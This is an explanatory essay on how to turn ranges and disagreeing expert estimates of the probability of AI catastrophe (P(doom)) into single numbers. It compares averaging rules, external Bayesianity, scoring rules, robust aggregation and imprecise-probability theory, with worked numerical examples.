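# Turning ranges and imprecise probabilities of AI catastrophe into usable numbers

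## What experts report and how it can be summarized

Researchers, company heads and forecasters regularly estimate the probability that artificial intelligence will cause a catastrophe, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. This probability is informally called P(doom). The estimates differ widely. The computer scientist Yann LeCun has put it below 0.01%, Roman Yampolskiy, also a computer scientist, has put it above 99%, and the alignment researcher Jan Leike has given a range of 10–90%. People who act on these estimates usually want one figure. A regulator has to compare the risk with a limit, an economist has to weigh the cost of a safety rule against the harm it would prevent, and an editor has to write a headline. They can average the estimates, take the median, use the midpoint of a range or leave the range as it is, and the choice can change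 the result severalfold.

An expert's probability of AI catastrophe, often called P(doom), is a credence, meaning a degree of belief in a claim, written as a number from 0 to 1 or as a percentage. Comparing credences, or averaging them by any formula, makes sense only if they are about the same claim. P(doom) figures often aren't, because people count different outcomes as doom, consider different time periods, and don't all assume that human-level AI will arrive.

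Answers to the same question can take three forms. One person may give a range, such as 1–10%, each member of a panel may give a single number, or each member may give a range. A wide spread among single numbers is a sign of disagreement, but it doesn't show how confident each person is in their number. One person's range reflects their own uncertainty, but how to interpret it depends on what they meant by the range.

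### Four things "1–10%" can mean

The speaker may think that one figure is right without knowing which. Neyman's thesis *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes a meteorologist who consults three equally trusted weather models about a hurricane heading for Miami and gets 10%, 25% and 70%. A report of "10–70%" would then give the lowest and highest results from competing models. Likewise, an AI researcher may get 1% from one picture of how the technology develops and 10% from another. The mixture reading assumes that exactly one of the stated probabilities is right and that nobody knows which. The speaker can then combine the values into a single number by weighting them. Equal weights on 1% and 10% give 5.5%, while weights of 80% and 20% give 2.8%. The weights can't be worked out from the two ends of the range. An interval for an unknown chance is similarly incomplete without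 a confidence level, since a speaker who is 50% sure that the chance lies between 1% and 10% has told us much less than one who is 99% sure.

A range can also be the belief itself, with no more exact number behind it. *Vague Credence* (Lyon 2015) describes an urn of 100 balls, 30 of them black and the other 70 red or blue in an unknown proportion. Some philosophers allow any single credence from 0 to 0.7 that a ball drawn at random is blue. Others reply that the evidence favors none of these numbers, so the credence should be the whole interval. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares this state of mind to a committee in which every member holds an exact probability. The committee's probabilities form a credal set, and the smallest and largest values they give to an event are its lower and upper probability. Unlike the mixture reading, this one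 gives the members no weights. Someone who is willing to weight them and act on the weighted average has a single credence.

A probability range can also describe the prices at which someone would bet. Offered a ticket that pays $1 if the catastrophe happens, someone might buy it for up to 1 cent and sell one for 10 cents or more, but refuse to trade at any price in between. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* explains that the lower probability is then the highest buying price and the upper probability is the lowest selling price. Bruno de Finetti, who tied degrees of belief to betting prices, assumed that the two prices coincide; C.A.B. Smith questioned this in 1961. The gap can come from wariness of the other bettor rather than doubt about the event. The forum essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* points out that an opponent's eagerness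 to take the other side is evidence that the opponent knows something, which is a reason to be cautious about both buying and selling. A bet on extinction is only a thought experiment, because nobody could collect the $1 if extinction happened.

Finally, the speaker may hold a fairly exact credence but report it loosely. People round, they have imperfect access to their own minds, and they hedge in public. Lyon gives his readers five seconds to say how likely it is that 1,000 fair coin tosses produce exactly 425 heads. Someone who knows the formula will still answer "less than 1%" because they don't have time to use it. In such cases the speaker has a best guess, but it need not be the midpoint of the range. For example, Lyon sketches his own confidence in rain as a curve that peaks at 80% and lies mostly between 55% and 90%, an interval whose midpoint is 72.5%.

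Asking for a best guess can often distinguish these cases. The person who rounded will give one, the person with competing models will start talking about how to weight them, and the person with a credal set will decline. Lyon notes that the causes can also combine, since someone may have an indeterminate credence and also report it badly.

### Odds and log-odds

Some of the summaries use odds instead of probabilities. An event with probability p has odds of p/(1−p), so a probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9, 50% means even odds, and 90% means odds of 9 to 1. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. They are −2.20 at 10%, 0 at 50% and +2.20 at 90%. Reversing the sign of an event's log-odds gives the log-odds that it does not happen.

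The log-odds scale stretches out small probabilities. Going from 10% to 1% is a step of 2.40, and going from 1% to 0.1% is a step of 2.31. On the probability scale, these steps are 9 and 0.9 percentage points.

Log-odds are useful because they turn Bayes' rule, the standard rule for learning from evidence, into addition. The rule multiplies a person's prior odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a warning sign is ten times as probable if a catastrophe is coming as if it is not. Someone at 1% moves from odds of 1 to 99 to odds of 10 to 99, or 9.2%, and someone at 50% moves to 90.9%. These are increases of about 8 and 41 percentage points, but in log-odds both are increases of 2.30, the natural logarithm of ten. This is why *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* treats log-odds as units for the strength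 of evidence.

### The formulas

Write p₁ to pₙ for the reports of n people, and o₁ to oₙ for the same reports as odds. With equal weight for everyone, the usual summaries are these:

| Summary | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean of probabilities | (p₁ + … + pₙ) / n |
| Median | the middle report in order of size; for even n, halfway between the middle two |
| Geometric mean of probabilities | (p₁ × … × pₙ)^(1/n) |
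| Geometric mean of odds | G = (o₁ × … × oₙ)^(1/n), then G / (1 + G) |
| Midpoint of a range from l to u | (l + u) / 2 |

Researchers call the arithmetic mean of probabilities the linear pool. *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) reviews it along with geometric pooling and multiplicative pooling, which multiplies probabilities instead of averaging them. Geometric pooling normally takes the geometric mean of people's probabilities for each outcome and then rescales the results to add up to 1, as in *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017). The rescaling is needed because geometric means generally don't add up to 1 over all the possible outcomes, even when each person's probabilities do. Arithmetic means do in that case, so the linear pool doesn't need this step.

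In Neyman's weather example, one forecaster gives sun, cloud and rain probabilities of 60%, 36% and 4%, and another gives them 75%, 5% and 20%. The geometric means are 67.1%, 13.4% and 8.9%, which add up to 89.4%. Rescaled to add up to 100%, they become 75%, 15% and 10%. We get the same answer if we write the forecasts as odds, 15:9:1 and 15:1:4, and take geometric means, which gives 15:3:2. For a yes-or-no event, the rescaled geometric mean of probabilities is therefore equivalent to the geometric mean of odds and to the plain average of the log-odds, once these are converted back into probabilities.

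### A panel of five

Suppose that five people put the probability of a catastrophe at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 50%.

| Report | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | −6.91 |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | −4.60 |
| 5% | 1 to 19 | −2.94 |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | −2.20 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |

The arithmetic mean of the five reports is 13.2%, and 10 of those 13.2 percentage points come from the one person who said 50%. The median is 5%.

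The log-odds of the five reports sum to −16.64, so their average is −3.33. The exponential of −3.33 is 0.0358, which is the geometric mean of the odds, or about 1 to 28. This converts to a probability of 0.0358/1.0358, or 3.5%. The product of the five probabilities, written as fractions, is 0.000000025. Its fifth root is 0.030, so the geometric mean of the probabilities is 3.0%.

The same panel yields 13.2%, 5%, 3.5% or 3.0% depending on the summary used, and the largest figure is more than four times the smallest. The summaries also differ in how much they change when one member gives a more extreme answer. If the most optimistic member goes from 0.1% to 0.001%, the arithmetic mean stays at 13.2% and the median at 5%, but the geometric mean of odds falls from 3.5% to 1.4%. If the most pessimistic member goes from 50% to 90%, the arithmetic mean rises to 21.2% and the geometric mean of odds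 to 5.3%, while the median stays at 5%. A single answer of exactly 0% makes the geometric mean of probabilities zero. It also makes the geometric mean of odds zero, unless another member answers 100%, in which case the geometric mean of odds is undefined.

### Why 10–90% can become 30%

People often turn a range into one number by treating its two ends as separate reports and averaging them. For 10–90%, the midpoint is 50%. The geometric mean of odds also gives 50%, because the odds at the two ends are 1/9 and 9, and their geometric mean is 1, which is a probability of 50%. But the geometric mean of probabilities is the square root of 0.1 × 0.9, which is 0.3, or 30%.

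The odd result comes from applying the geometric mean only to the probability of catastrophe. If that probability is 10–90%, the probability of no catastrophe is also 10–90%, and the geometric mean is 30% for each. The two should add up to 100%, but they add up to 60%. Rescaling them to 100% gives 50% each. The same problem is harder to see in the panel of five, where the geometric mean is 3.0% for catastrophe and 84.2% for no catastrophe. Rescaling that pair gives 3.5% for catastrophe, the same result as the geometric mean of odds. When all the probabilities are small, the geometric mean of probabilities and the geometric mean of odds give nearly equal results. For 1–10%, both round to 3.2%, while the midpoint is 5.5%.

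To get a single number from a panel's ranges, an analyst must choose how to reduce each range and how to combine the results across experts. Suppose three members answer 1–10%, 5–20% and 10–90%. Taking the midpoint of each range and then the arithmetic mean gives 22.7%. Combining the same midpoints by the geometric mean of odds gives 16.8%, and using the geometric mean of odds for both steps gives 13.5%. The analyst can also leave the ranges unreduced and report the span from 1% to 90%. The survey *Opinion Pooling* treats pooling through imprecise probabilities as a separate approach alongside the averaging rules.

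### What makes a number usable

A number is useful for a decision if it can be used to calculate expected loss, which is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. Suppose a catastrophe would cause a loss of 1,000 units, and a precaution that removes the whole risk costs 50. The expected loss is 132 with the panel's arithmetic mean, which justifies the precaution, but only 35 with the geometric mean of odds, which does not. With the median, it is 50, exactly what the precaution costs. A range of 1–10% gives expected losses from 10 to 100, so somebody still has to decide which part of the range to use.

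It should also be possible to compare the number with a threshold. The threshold affects how much the choice of summary matters. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) proves that, for two reports, the arithmetic mean and the geometric mean of odds always fall on the same side of 50%. Reports of 30% and 80%, for instance, give 55% and 57% respectively. But the two means can fall on opposite sides of the low thresholds that matter for catastrophes. Reports of 1% and 10% give 5.5% and 3.2%, which are on either side of a 4% limit.

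It should be possible to update the number on new evidence. Bayes' rule updates a single credence directly. For a range, the rule has to be applied to both ends, and the result can look strange. The earlier warning sign, which is ten times as probable if a catastrophe is coming as if one is not, turns 1–10% into 9–53%. The new range is almost five times as wide in percentage points, though its width in log-odds is unchanged.

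The summary number should also have a meaning that can be explained. The median of 5% means that at least half the panel said 5% or more and at least half said 5% or less. The arithmetic mean of 13.2% is the probability of catastrophe if one of the five panelists is right and each is equally likely to be that person. The geometric mean of odds, 3.5%, is the probability someone would assign if they started from the same point as the panel and received evidence of the panel's average strength. The 3.0% is hard to explain in a similar way, and it depends on whether the question was about catastrophe or its absence.

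A report that draws a single number from an expert's range should say who chose it. The philosopher Mark Kaplan, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, objects that a person who names 0.8 only because somebody demanded a figure may have no reason for 0.8, and he calls the demand false precision. A figure the expert offered as a best guess is at least the expert's own, but the expert may never have believed a figure that an analyst computed from the two ends of the range.

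## Mathematical arguments for averaging probabilities or odds

Theorists judge pooling rules in two main ways. They either list properties that a good rule should have and prove which rules have them, or model how experts get their information and work out what someone with all of it would believe. The first method has produced one strong argument for the arithmetic mean of probabilities and another for the geometric mean of odds. Using the second, theorists have shown when each mean goes wrong and why no formula that uses only the reported numbers can always be right.

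### Adding up exclusive outcomes

*Average probabilities, not log odds* gives an example in which exactly one of three events, A, B and C, will happen. Each of three experts gives a different event 50% and the other two 25% each, so their odds on A are 1 to 1, 1 to 3 and 1 to 3. The geometric mean of these odds is 0.48, which converts to a probability of 32.5%. B and C also get 32.5%, so the three probabilities add up to only about 97%. The arithmetic mean of the experts' probabilities is 33.3% for each event, which adds up to 100%.

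We can also apply the geometric mean of odds to the event "A or B". That event is the opposite of C, so it gets 67.5%, but the separate figures for A and B add up to 65%. A rule respects marginalization if pooling the experts' totals for a broad event gives the same answer as pooling their figures for its parts and adding the results. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) explains that linear pooling has this property and logarithmic pooling does not. János Aczél and Carl Wagner proved a stronger result in 1980: on questions with more than two outcomes, weighted arithmetic means are the only rules that keep a unanimous panel's figures unchanged and make the pooled probability of each event depend only on the experts' probabilities for that event. Neyman and Roughgarden cite this result in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*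 (2021).

Probabilities pooled by the geometric mean of odds can fail to sum to 1 only when a panel reports on three or more outcomes. Defenders of the method reply that an analyst can then rescale the figures, which gives A, B and C a third each. *Average probabilities, not log odds* answers that the result then depends on which questions the analyst asked. A gets 32.5% if the experts report only on A, and 33.3% if they also report on B and C. Splitting up the alternatives to A can raise A's pooled probability but never lower it, so the analyst knows the direction of any change before hearing the answers. Real evidence never shifts a probability in a predictable direction, because anyone who could foresee the direction should already have adjusted their probability. Pettigrew and Weisberg, in *Geometric Pooling*, accordingly define the geometric pool only relative to a stated list of outcomes.

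The choice of which outcomes to list can matter a great deal for AI catastrophe. Suppose that two experts both put the total risk at 10%. One divides it into 9% for human extinction and 1% for a permanent loss of control that people survive, and the other divides it the opposite way. Geometric pooling gives a total risk of 10% if the analyst lists only catastrophe and no catastrophe. If the analyst lists extinction, loss of control and no catastrophe, the geometric means are 3%, 3% and 90%, which rescale to 3.1%, 3.1% and 93.8%. The total risk is then about 6.2%, although both experts put it at 10%. The arithmetic mean gives a total of 10% with either list.

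The arithmetic mean is also exactly correct on the mixture reading if each expert is equally likely to be the one who is right. This assumes that the other experts' reports add no information to the right expert's report, and that the reported probabilities are not evidence of who is right.

The arithmetic mean can also be nearly right when each expert holds a different part of the evidence. Pettigrew and Weisberg consider people who watch separate tosses of the same coin. If one person sees 10 heads in 100 tosses and another sees 30 heads in another 100, they will put the chance of heads on the next toss at about 10% and 30%. Together they have seen 40 heads in 200 tosses, or 20%, which is the arithmetic mean. The geometric mean of odds is 17.9%. But this argument needs large samples of equal size, which nobody has for AI catastrophe.

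### Updating on shared evidence

The best-known theoretical argument for the geometric mean of odds concerns evidence that every expert sees. Suppose two experts put the probability of catastrophe at 1% and 10%. Both see the warning sign from the earlier examples and agree that it multiplies the odds of catastrophe by ten. An analyst can pool their original probabilities and then update the result, or pool the probabilities after each expert has updated. A pooling rule is externally Bayesian if both orders always give the same result.

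| Rule | Pool, then update | Update, then pool |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean of probabilities | 5.5%, then 36.8% | 9.2% and 52.6%, then 30.9% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 3.2%, then 25.1% | 9.2% and 52.6%, then 25.1% |

The geometric mean of odds passes because the warning sign adds 2.30 to each expert's log-odds and therefore adds 2.30 to their average. *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015) notes that unequal weights also work, provided they sum to 1. If they summed to 1.5, the pool would count the shared evidence one and a half times.

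A 1984 theorem by the statistician Christian Genest, which people sometimes cite as proof that only this rule is externally Bayesian, covers only rules under which, apart from the final rescaling, the pooled probability of each outcome depends only on the experts' probabilities for that outcome. Among those rules, only logarithmic pools whose weights sum to 1 are externally Bayesian, and the weights have to be equal only if we also require the rule to treat all experts alike. The uniqueness doesn't extend to yes-or-no questions. On these, the median of an odd-sized panel is also externally Bayesian, because shared evidence shifts everyone's log-odds by the same amount and leaves the same person in the middle. Neyman and Roughgarden call logarithmic pooling arguably the most natural externally Bayesian method, but not the only one.

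Critics object that new evidence should also change how much the analyst trusts each expert. Suppose the warning sign has a 50% chance of appearing if a catastrophe is coming and a 5% chance otherwise. The expert at 10% then gave the sign a 9.5% chance of appearing, and the expert at 1% gave it about 5.5%. On the mixture reading, the sign's appearance makes the more worried expert more likely to be right, and Bayes' rule moves the weights from 50:50 to about 64:36. With these weights, the arithmetic mean of the updated probabilities is 36.8%, the same as the analyst gets by pooling first and then updating. The arithmetic mean therefore fails external Bayesianity only if the weights stay fixed. Someone who thinks that one expert is right has no reason to keep them fixed, so for that person external Bayesianity is a poor reason to prefer averaging log-odds.

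A more complicated formula can't combine the advantages of both means. On questions with more than two outcomes, the only rule that is externally Bayesian and also respects marginalization is to always copy one chosen expert. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* credits this point to O'Hagan and colleagues. It also reports a more radical response from the statistician Dennis Lindley and from Genest and James Zidek, who argued that a pooled probability is not any single person's belief and so need not behave like one.

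External Bayesianity also doesn't apply when experts hold different data, as *Joining and splitting models with Markov melding* (2016) points out, because it covers only evidence that every expert receives. *Dual Boundary Condition Inference* (2026) credits Dietrich and List with showing that shared information supports geometric pooling, while information that each expert receives separately supports multiplicative pooling. In the coin example, one person sees 70 heads in 100 tosses and another sees 30 heads in a different 100. If they geometrically pool their probabilities for every possible bias of the coin, Pettigrew and Weisberg prove that the result matches what one person would believe after 50 heads in 100 tosses. The two have actually seen 100 heads in 200, so the pool gets the direction of the evidence right but understates its strength.

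### Reports near zero

Suppose an outsider puts an event at 10% and a well-informed insider puts it at 0.1%. The geometric mean of their odds gives a probability of 1.04%. If the insider had said 0.01%, it would give 0.33%. The arithmetic mean of the probabilities barely changes, from 5.05% to 5.005%.

Whether the insider's number should affect the result depends on how reliable it is. Neyman and Roughgarden, in *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses*, defend logarithmic pooling for calibrated experts, whose 10% forecasts come true 10% of the time, and so on for other probabilities. In their example, one expert gives two outcomes 0.1% and 99.9%, and another gives them 50% each. If both are calibrated, the confident expert must have strong evidence, while the other may have none, so the logarithmic pool's result of about 3% and 97% makes more sense than the linear pool's 25% and 75%.

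However, a low probability isn't always a sign of strong evidence. *Average probabilities, not log odds* describes two experts who forecast the next 20 tosses of a coin. One gives every sequence the same probability, about one in a million. The other gives one particular sequence 10%. Here the expert with the higher probability for that sequence claims special knowledge. Similarly, someone who puts AI catastrophe at 0.1% may have strong evidence of safety, or may have begun with the view that such catastrophes are extremely rare and learned little since.

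The sensitivity of log-odds also gives any single member something close to a veto. If nine members of a panel of ten say 10% and one says one in a billion, the geometric mean of odds is 1.7%. If that one member says one in a quadrillion instead, it falls to 0.4%. The arithmetic mean is 9% in both cases, and no single member of the panel can move it by more than 10 percentage points.

For rare events, though, 10 percentage points is enormous. A reader of *Average probabilities, not log odds* replied with the example of a lottery in which nine people put the chance of winning at 1 in 100 million and one confused person puts it at 1 in 10. The arithmetic mean is about 1 in 100, which would make a ticket well worth buying. The geometric mean of odds is about 1 in 20 million. When most of a panel gives low figures, one careless high answer can greatly raise the arithmetic mean, while one careless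 answer near zero can greatly lower the geometric mean of odds.

### The link with scoring rules

Another argument uses proper scoring rules, which grade forecasts so that forecasters expect their best score when they state the probability they actually believe. The two best-known are the Brier score, where the penalty is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, and the logarithmic score, where the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened.

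Suppose one expert says 10% and another says 50%, and you know nothing else. You could copy one expert's answer at random or report a number in between. The table compares the expected penalties.

| Scoring rule and strategy | Penalty if the event happens | Penalty if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Brier, copy a random expert | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| Brier, report 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| Logarithmic, copy a random expert | 1.50 | 0.40 |
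| Logarithmic, report 25% | 1.39 | 0.29 |

Under the Brier score, reporting 30%, the arithmetic mean of the two probabilities, lowers the penalty by 0.04 whatever happens, and no other report guarantees as large a reduction. Under the logarithmic score, the largest guaranteed reduction is about 0.11, which comes from reporting 25%, the probability corresponding to the geometric mean of the two odds.

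Neyman and Roughgarden proved that this holds for proper scoring rules in general. For each rule, they consider the gap between a forecaster's score if the event happens and their score if it does not. The forecast that guarantees the largest improvement in score is the one whose gap equals the average of the experts' gaps. Under the Brier score, the gap rises linearly with the probability, so this means averaging the experts' probabilities. Under the logarithmic score, the gap equals the log-odds, so it means averaging their log-odds.

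The theorem guarantees a margin only over copying a random expert, which is a weak benchmark. It does not show that 25% will earn a better logarithmic score than 30% on average. If events of this kind happen 30% of the time, reporting 30% is best under both the logarithmic and Brier scores. A later section uses forecasting records to compare how the two means score on real questions. The theorem is more useful for keeping an analyst's pooling method consistent with how they grade forecasts. Forecasts of 1% and 0.1% can get very different logarithmic scores but get almost the same Brier score. Neyman and Roughgarden suggest that a person who cares about that difference when grading forecasts should also care about it when pooling them.

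### Why averages are underconfident

Even if every expert is calibrated, the average of their probabilities usually is not. Roopesh Ranjan and Tilmann Gneiting proved this for linear pools in 2010, and *Forecast combinations* (2022) reviews their work. For example, suppose an event happens half the time, and two calibrated experts with independent evidence each always say either 20% or 80%. When both say 80%, each expert's evidence favors the event by 4 to 1. Their combined evidence favors it by 16 to 1, so the event happens 94% of the time, but the average of their probabilities is only 80%.

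Such an average is underconfident: it stays too close to the base rate, the overall frequency of the event. Whenever calibrated experts disagree, averaging cancels part of the variation in their reports, so the outcomes vary more strongly than the average does. The geometric mean of odds doesn't fix this in this example, since it is also 80% when both experts say 80%.

Forecasters often respond by extremizing, which means multiplying the pooled log-odds by a factor above 1 to push the probability away from 50%. A factor of 2 turns 80% into 94%, the correct answer here. But a calibrated pool is too close to the experts' starting point, which need not be 50%. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives two cases in which two experts with independent evidence both arrive at 25%. If they started from 50%, each found evidence of 3 to 1 against the event, and the right combined answer is 10%. If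 they started from 10%, each found evidence of 3 to 1 in favor, and the right answer is 50%. Extremizing with a factor of 2 gives 10% in both cases, which moves the estimate the wrong way in the second.

This is a serious obstacle when combining forecasts of AI catastrophe, because experts have no agreed starting probability. Ranjan and Gneiting's remedy, the beta-transformed linear pool, passes the arithmetic mean through an adjustable curve. Analysts fit the curve to past forecasts and outcomes, but there are no past AI catastrophes to use.

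### The same numbers can call for different answers

The philosopher Toby Ord has an example in which every kind of average fails. A dealer shuffles a Jack, a Queen and a King and gives one card each to A, B and C. The highest card wins. A and B look only at their own cards, and each privately tells you the chance that C will win. Both say 50%. Either would have said 0% if they held the King, so C must have it. The right answer is 100%, while the arithmetic mean, the median and the geometric mean of odds are all 50%.

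Suppose two people each give a 50% chance of heads on a fair coin toss. The right combined probability is 50%. Any formula that uses only the two reports must give the same result for the coin and the cards, so it must be wrong about at least one of them.

In Ord's game, someone who knows the rules can work out the truth from the reports. *Robust Forecast Aggregation* (Arieli, Babichenko and Smorodinsky, 2018) gives an example where even someone who knows the rules cannot do this. In essence, two experts each see a separate random bit, 0 or 1, and the event happens exactly when the bits differ. Each expert learns nothing about the event from one bit and reports 50%. They would know the outcome if they compared bits, but nobody can work it out from two reports of 50%.

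### What theory can guarantee when the overlap is unknown

Robust aggregation is the study of pooling rules that limit the worst-case error when the analyst doesn't know how the experts' information overlaps. Arieli and colleagues measure this error as regret, the expected squared difference between the pooled probability and the probability that a person with all the experts' information would give. For two experts, the lowest worst-case regret that a rule can guarantee depends heavily on what the analyst can assume.

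| Assumption about the two experts | Lowest worst-case regret | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | Always say 50% |
| One knows everything the other knows, and possibly more | 0.0225 | Average with more weight on the more extreme report |
| Their evidence is independent, given the outcome | Between 0.0225 and 0.0226 | Add the log-odds, each multiplied by 0.517 |

The arithmetic mean has a worst-case regret of 0.0625 under both of the more favorable assumptions. This worst case occurs when one expert knows nothing and says 50% while the other knows the answer and says 0% or 100%. The mean is then 25% or 75%, which is 25 percentage points from the correct answer.

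The log-odds rule for independent evidence comes from *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (Chen, Peng and Tang, 2026). A multiplier of 0.5 for each expert would make it the geometric mean of odds, so the best rule of this type is that mean with very slight extremizing. The paper also finds that when even complete information may leave the outcome uncertain, the best multiplier is 0.585, with a regret of 0.0255.

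These results favor log-odds, but they only weakly support using log-odds for small probabilities. A regret of 0.0226 corresponds to a typical error of 15 percentage points. Squared error is also barely affected by mistakes near zero. Reporting 1% when the right answer is 0.1% adds less than 0.0001 to it, so a rule could score almost perfectly and still overstate the risk of catastrophe tenfold.

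Larger panels don't solve the problem. Arieli and colleagues proved that, if the analyst doesn't know the experts' starting probability, the best guarantee falls to that of always saying 50% as the number of experts with independent evidence grows. For example, if a hundred such experts all say 25%, instead of the two in the earlier pair of cases, the event is almost certain not to happen if they started from 50%, and almost certain to happen if they started from 10%.

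More positive results need an assumption about diminishing returns. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, study forecasts of any numerical quantity and assume, roughly, that each further expert's information adds less than the one before. They measure a rule by how much of the possible improvement over the starting estimate it guarantees. With five experts, copying one at random guarantees 20%, and the arithmetic mean guarantees about 34%, close to the upper limit of 36% for any rule that uses only the forecasts. An analyst who also knows the starting estimate can guarantee 41% by pushing the average away from it.

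Guo, Li and Mu (2026), in *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts*, describe an alternative to averaging that assumes only that the experts are calibrated and that the analyst can see how often each combination of reports occurs. In their weather example, two forecasters each say either 1/3 or 2/3. On a third of the days both say 1/3, and on the rest they disagree. Both can be calibrated only if it never rains when they agree and rains two thirds of the time when they disagree. Both averages would instead give 1/3 when they agree and 1/2 when they disagree. Tang and Zhang (2026), in *Algorithmic Expert Aggregation*, show how to merge calibrated experts into a better calibrated one, but the analyst must know what each expert would report in every possible situation. Neither method can be used on a single round of P(doom) estimates, because one round doesn't show how often each combination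 of reports would occur or how each expert would answer in other circumstances.

An analyst can, however, also ask experts to predict each other's forecasts. *Robust forecast aggregation via additional queries* (Frongillo, Monroe and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel in which each member knows one private number and one number that all of them share. Each number has an expected value of zero, and the analyst wants the sum of all the private numbers plus the shared one. Each expert's forecast is their private number plus the shared number. With many experts, no formula applied to these forecasts alone can guarantee much improvement over a guess of zero. But if the analyst asks one expert to predict another's forecast, the answer is the shared number. Subtracting it from each forecast gives the private numbers, so the analyst can calculate the total exactly. A survey on AI catastrophe could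 easily ask respondents what they expect the others to say, although the exact result assumes that experts agree on the starting probabilities and know who has seen what.

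## From a range to one probability: what imprecise-probability theory says

The pooling rules in the previous section take one number from each expert, so an analyst has to turn an answer like 0.1–50% into a single figure before averaging it. Imprecise-probability theory clarifies what the analyst adds to the expert's answer by doing this, and shows that keeping the range also has drawbacks.

### What a range represents

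The philosopher Isaac Levi called the set of probabilities behind a range a "credal set". He wanted such sets to describe only people who have no exact credence, not people who have one but report it loosely. The statistician Peter Walley made a similar distinction in 1991, but thought that most such sets describe a person only partly, capturing just some of the bets they would accept.

The philosopher Jim Joyce defends ranges by pointing to differences in evidence. Suppose you have seen one coin land heads in about half of 100 tosses, and have never seen another coin tossed. If you had to give a single probability of heads, you would say 50% for both. Joyce would give 50% for the familiar coin and 0–100% for the unfamiliar one, which shows that you have evidence about only one of them. But the width of a range doesn't reliably measure how much evidence you have. The Stanford Encyclopedia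 of Philosophy gives an example in which two equally reliable witnesses contradict each other about a coin's bias, so the range stays wide even though they supply plenty of evidence.

A range for the probability of an event also determines the range for the opposite event. If the probability of catastrophe is 0.1–50%, the probability of no catastrophe is 50–99.9%. Under the betting interpretation from the first section, a person with a range can refuse both sides of a bet, whereas a person with a single credence always finds at least one side acceptable. This is because if buying the bet has a negative expected value, selling it at the same price has a positive expected value.

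The forum post *Imprecise Probability I* compares the width of such a range to the spread between a stock's buying and selling prices, which widens around an earnings call, when traders expect new private information to reach the market. The philosopher Jon Williamson objects that a person may refuse all but very favorable bets, and that we can infer little about their beliefs from such refusals.

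There is some evidence that people's uncertainty doesn't always reduce to a single hidden number. In a problem Daniel Ellsberg devised in 1961, an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people prefer betting on red to betting on blue, but also prefer betting on "not red" to betting on "not blue". No single assignment of probabilities fits both choices, because the first requires red to be more probable than blue and the second requires the reverse. A credal set that gives red exactly 1/3 and blue anything from 0 to 2/3 allows both choices for someone who dislikes unknown odds. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein suggest instead that people are used to bets the other side can rig, so they avoid bets whose odds someone could have manipulated.

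### Why a range is not a uniform distribution

Reading 1–10% to mean that every figure in the range is equally likely adds information the speaker didn't give. Schoenfield (2017), in *The Accuracy and Rationality of Imprecise Credences*, discusses a coin whose chance of landing heads is known only to lie between 5% and 95%. A uniform distribution over those chances gives a credence of 50% in heads. It also implies 50% confidence that the coin's chance of heads lies between 27.5% and 72.5%, which nothing in the evidence supports.

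Joyce goes further and objects to the answer of 50% itself, arguing that it treats the other possible chances as if the speaker had reason to rule them out. This seems too strong, since a person can consider every chance from 5% to 95% possible and still settle on 50% for the next toss. The objection works better against the uniform distribution, which makes definite claims about which chances are likely.

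A uniform distribution also depends on the units. The range 1–10% is the same as "between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10". If every percentage in the range is equally likely, the average probability is 5.5%. If every number from 10 to 100 is equally likely to be the N in "1 in N", the average is 2.6%. Climate modelers face the same problem with two quantities that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions, the time ice stays in a cloud and the rate at which it falls. These are inversely related, so a uniform distribution over either is non-uniform over the other. A credal set containing every possible distribution avoids this problem because it favors none of them.

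Some credal sets also have gaps. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, in *Scoring imprecise credences*, imagine finding a coin near a factory that makes only two kinds of trick coin, one with a 25% chance of heads and the other with a 75% chance. Summarizing this as "25–75%" is misleading because the range includes many chances that no coin from the factory has, such as the midpoint of 50%. If the two kinds are equally common, 50% is still the right credence for heads on the next toss. But the probability of two heads in a row is 31%, rather than the 25% an analyst would get by treating the coin as fair.

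### Five ways to get one number

The table applies five rules to the range of 0.1–50% and to two ranges from earlier sections.

| Rule | 0.1–50% | 1–10% | 10–90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum entropy | 50% | 10% | 50% |
| Midpoint | 25% | 5.5% | 50% |
| Mean of a uniform spread over log-odds | 10% | 4.0% | 50% |
| Mean of a uniform spread over log-probability | 8% | 3.9% | 36% |
| Geometric mean of odds of the two ends | 3.1% | 3.2% | 50% |

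For the range 0.1–50%, the largest probability given by the rules is about 16 times the smallest, so the choice of rule could easily decide a policy question. For example, the precaution in the first section, which cost 50 units and prevented a loss of 1,000, is worth buying if the probability of catastrophe is above 5%. Four of the rules give a probability above that threshold, but the geometric mean of odds does not.

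Maximum entropy picks the least committal probability that the range allows. For a yes-or-no event, this is the value closest to 50%, so any range below 50% is reduced to its upper end. The method treats the listed outcomes as being as close to equally likely as the evidence allows, so the answer depends on how the outcomes are listed. With a range of 10–90% and two outcomes, catastrophe and no catastrophe, it gives 50%. If the analyst splits catastrophe into human extinction and a survivable loss of control, each of the three outcomes gets a third, and the probability of catastrophe rises to 67%. Williamson, who defends the method, replies that the choice of language encodes some of our evidence. But here the analyst has only divided the same harms into finer categories, which is no reason to think them more likely.

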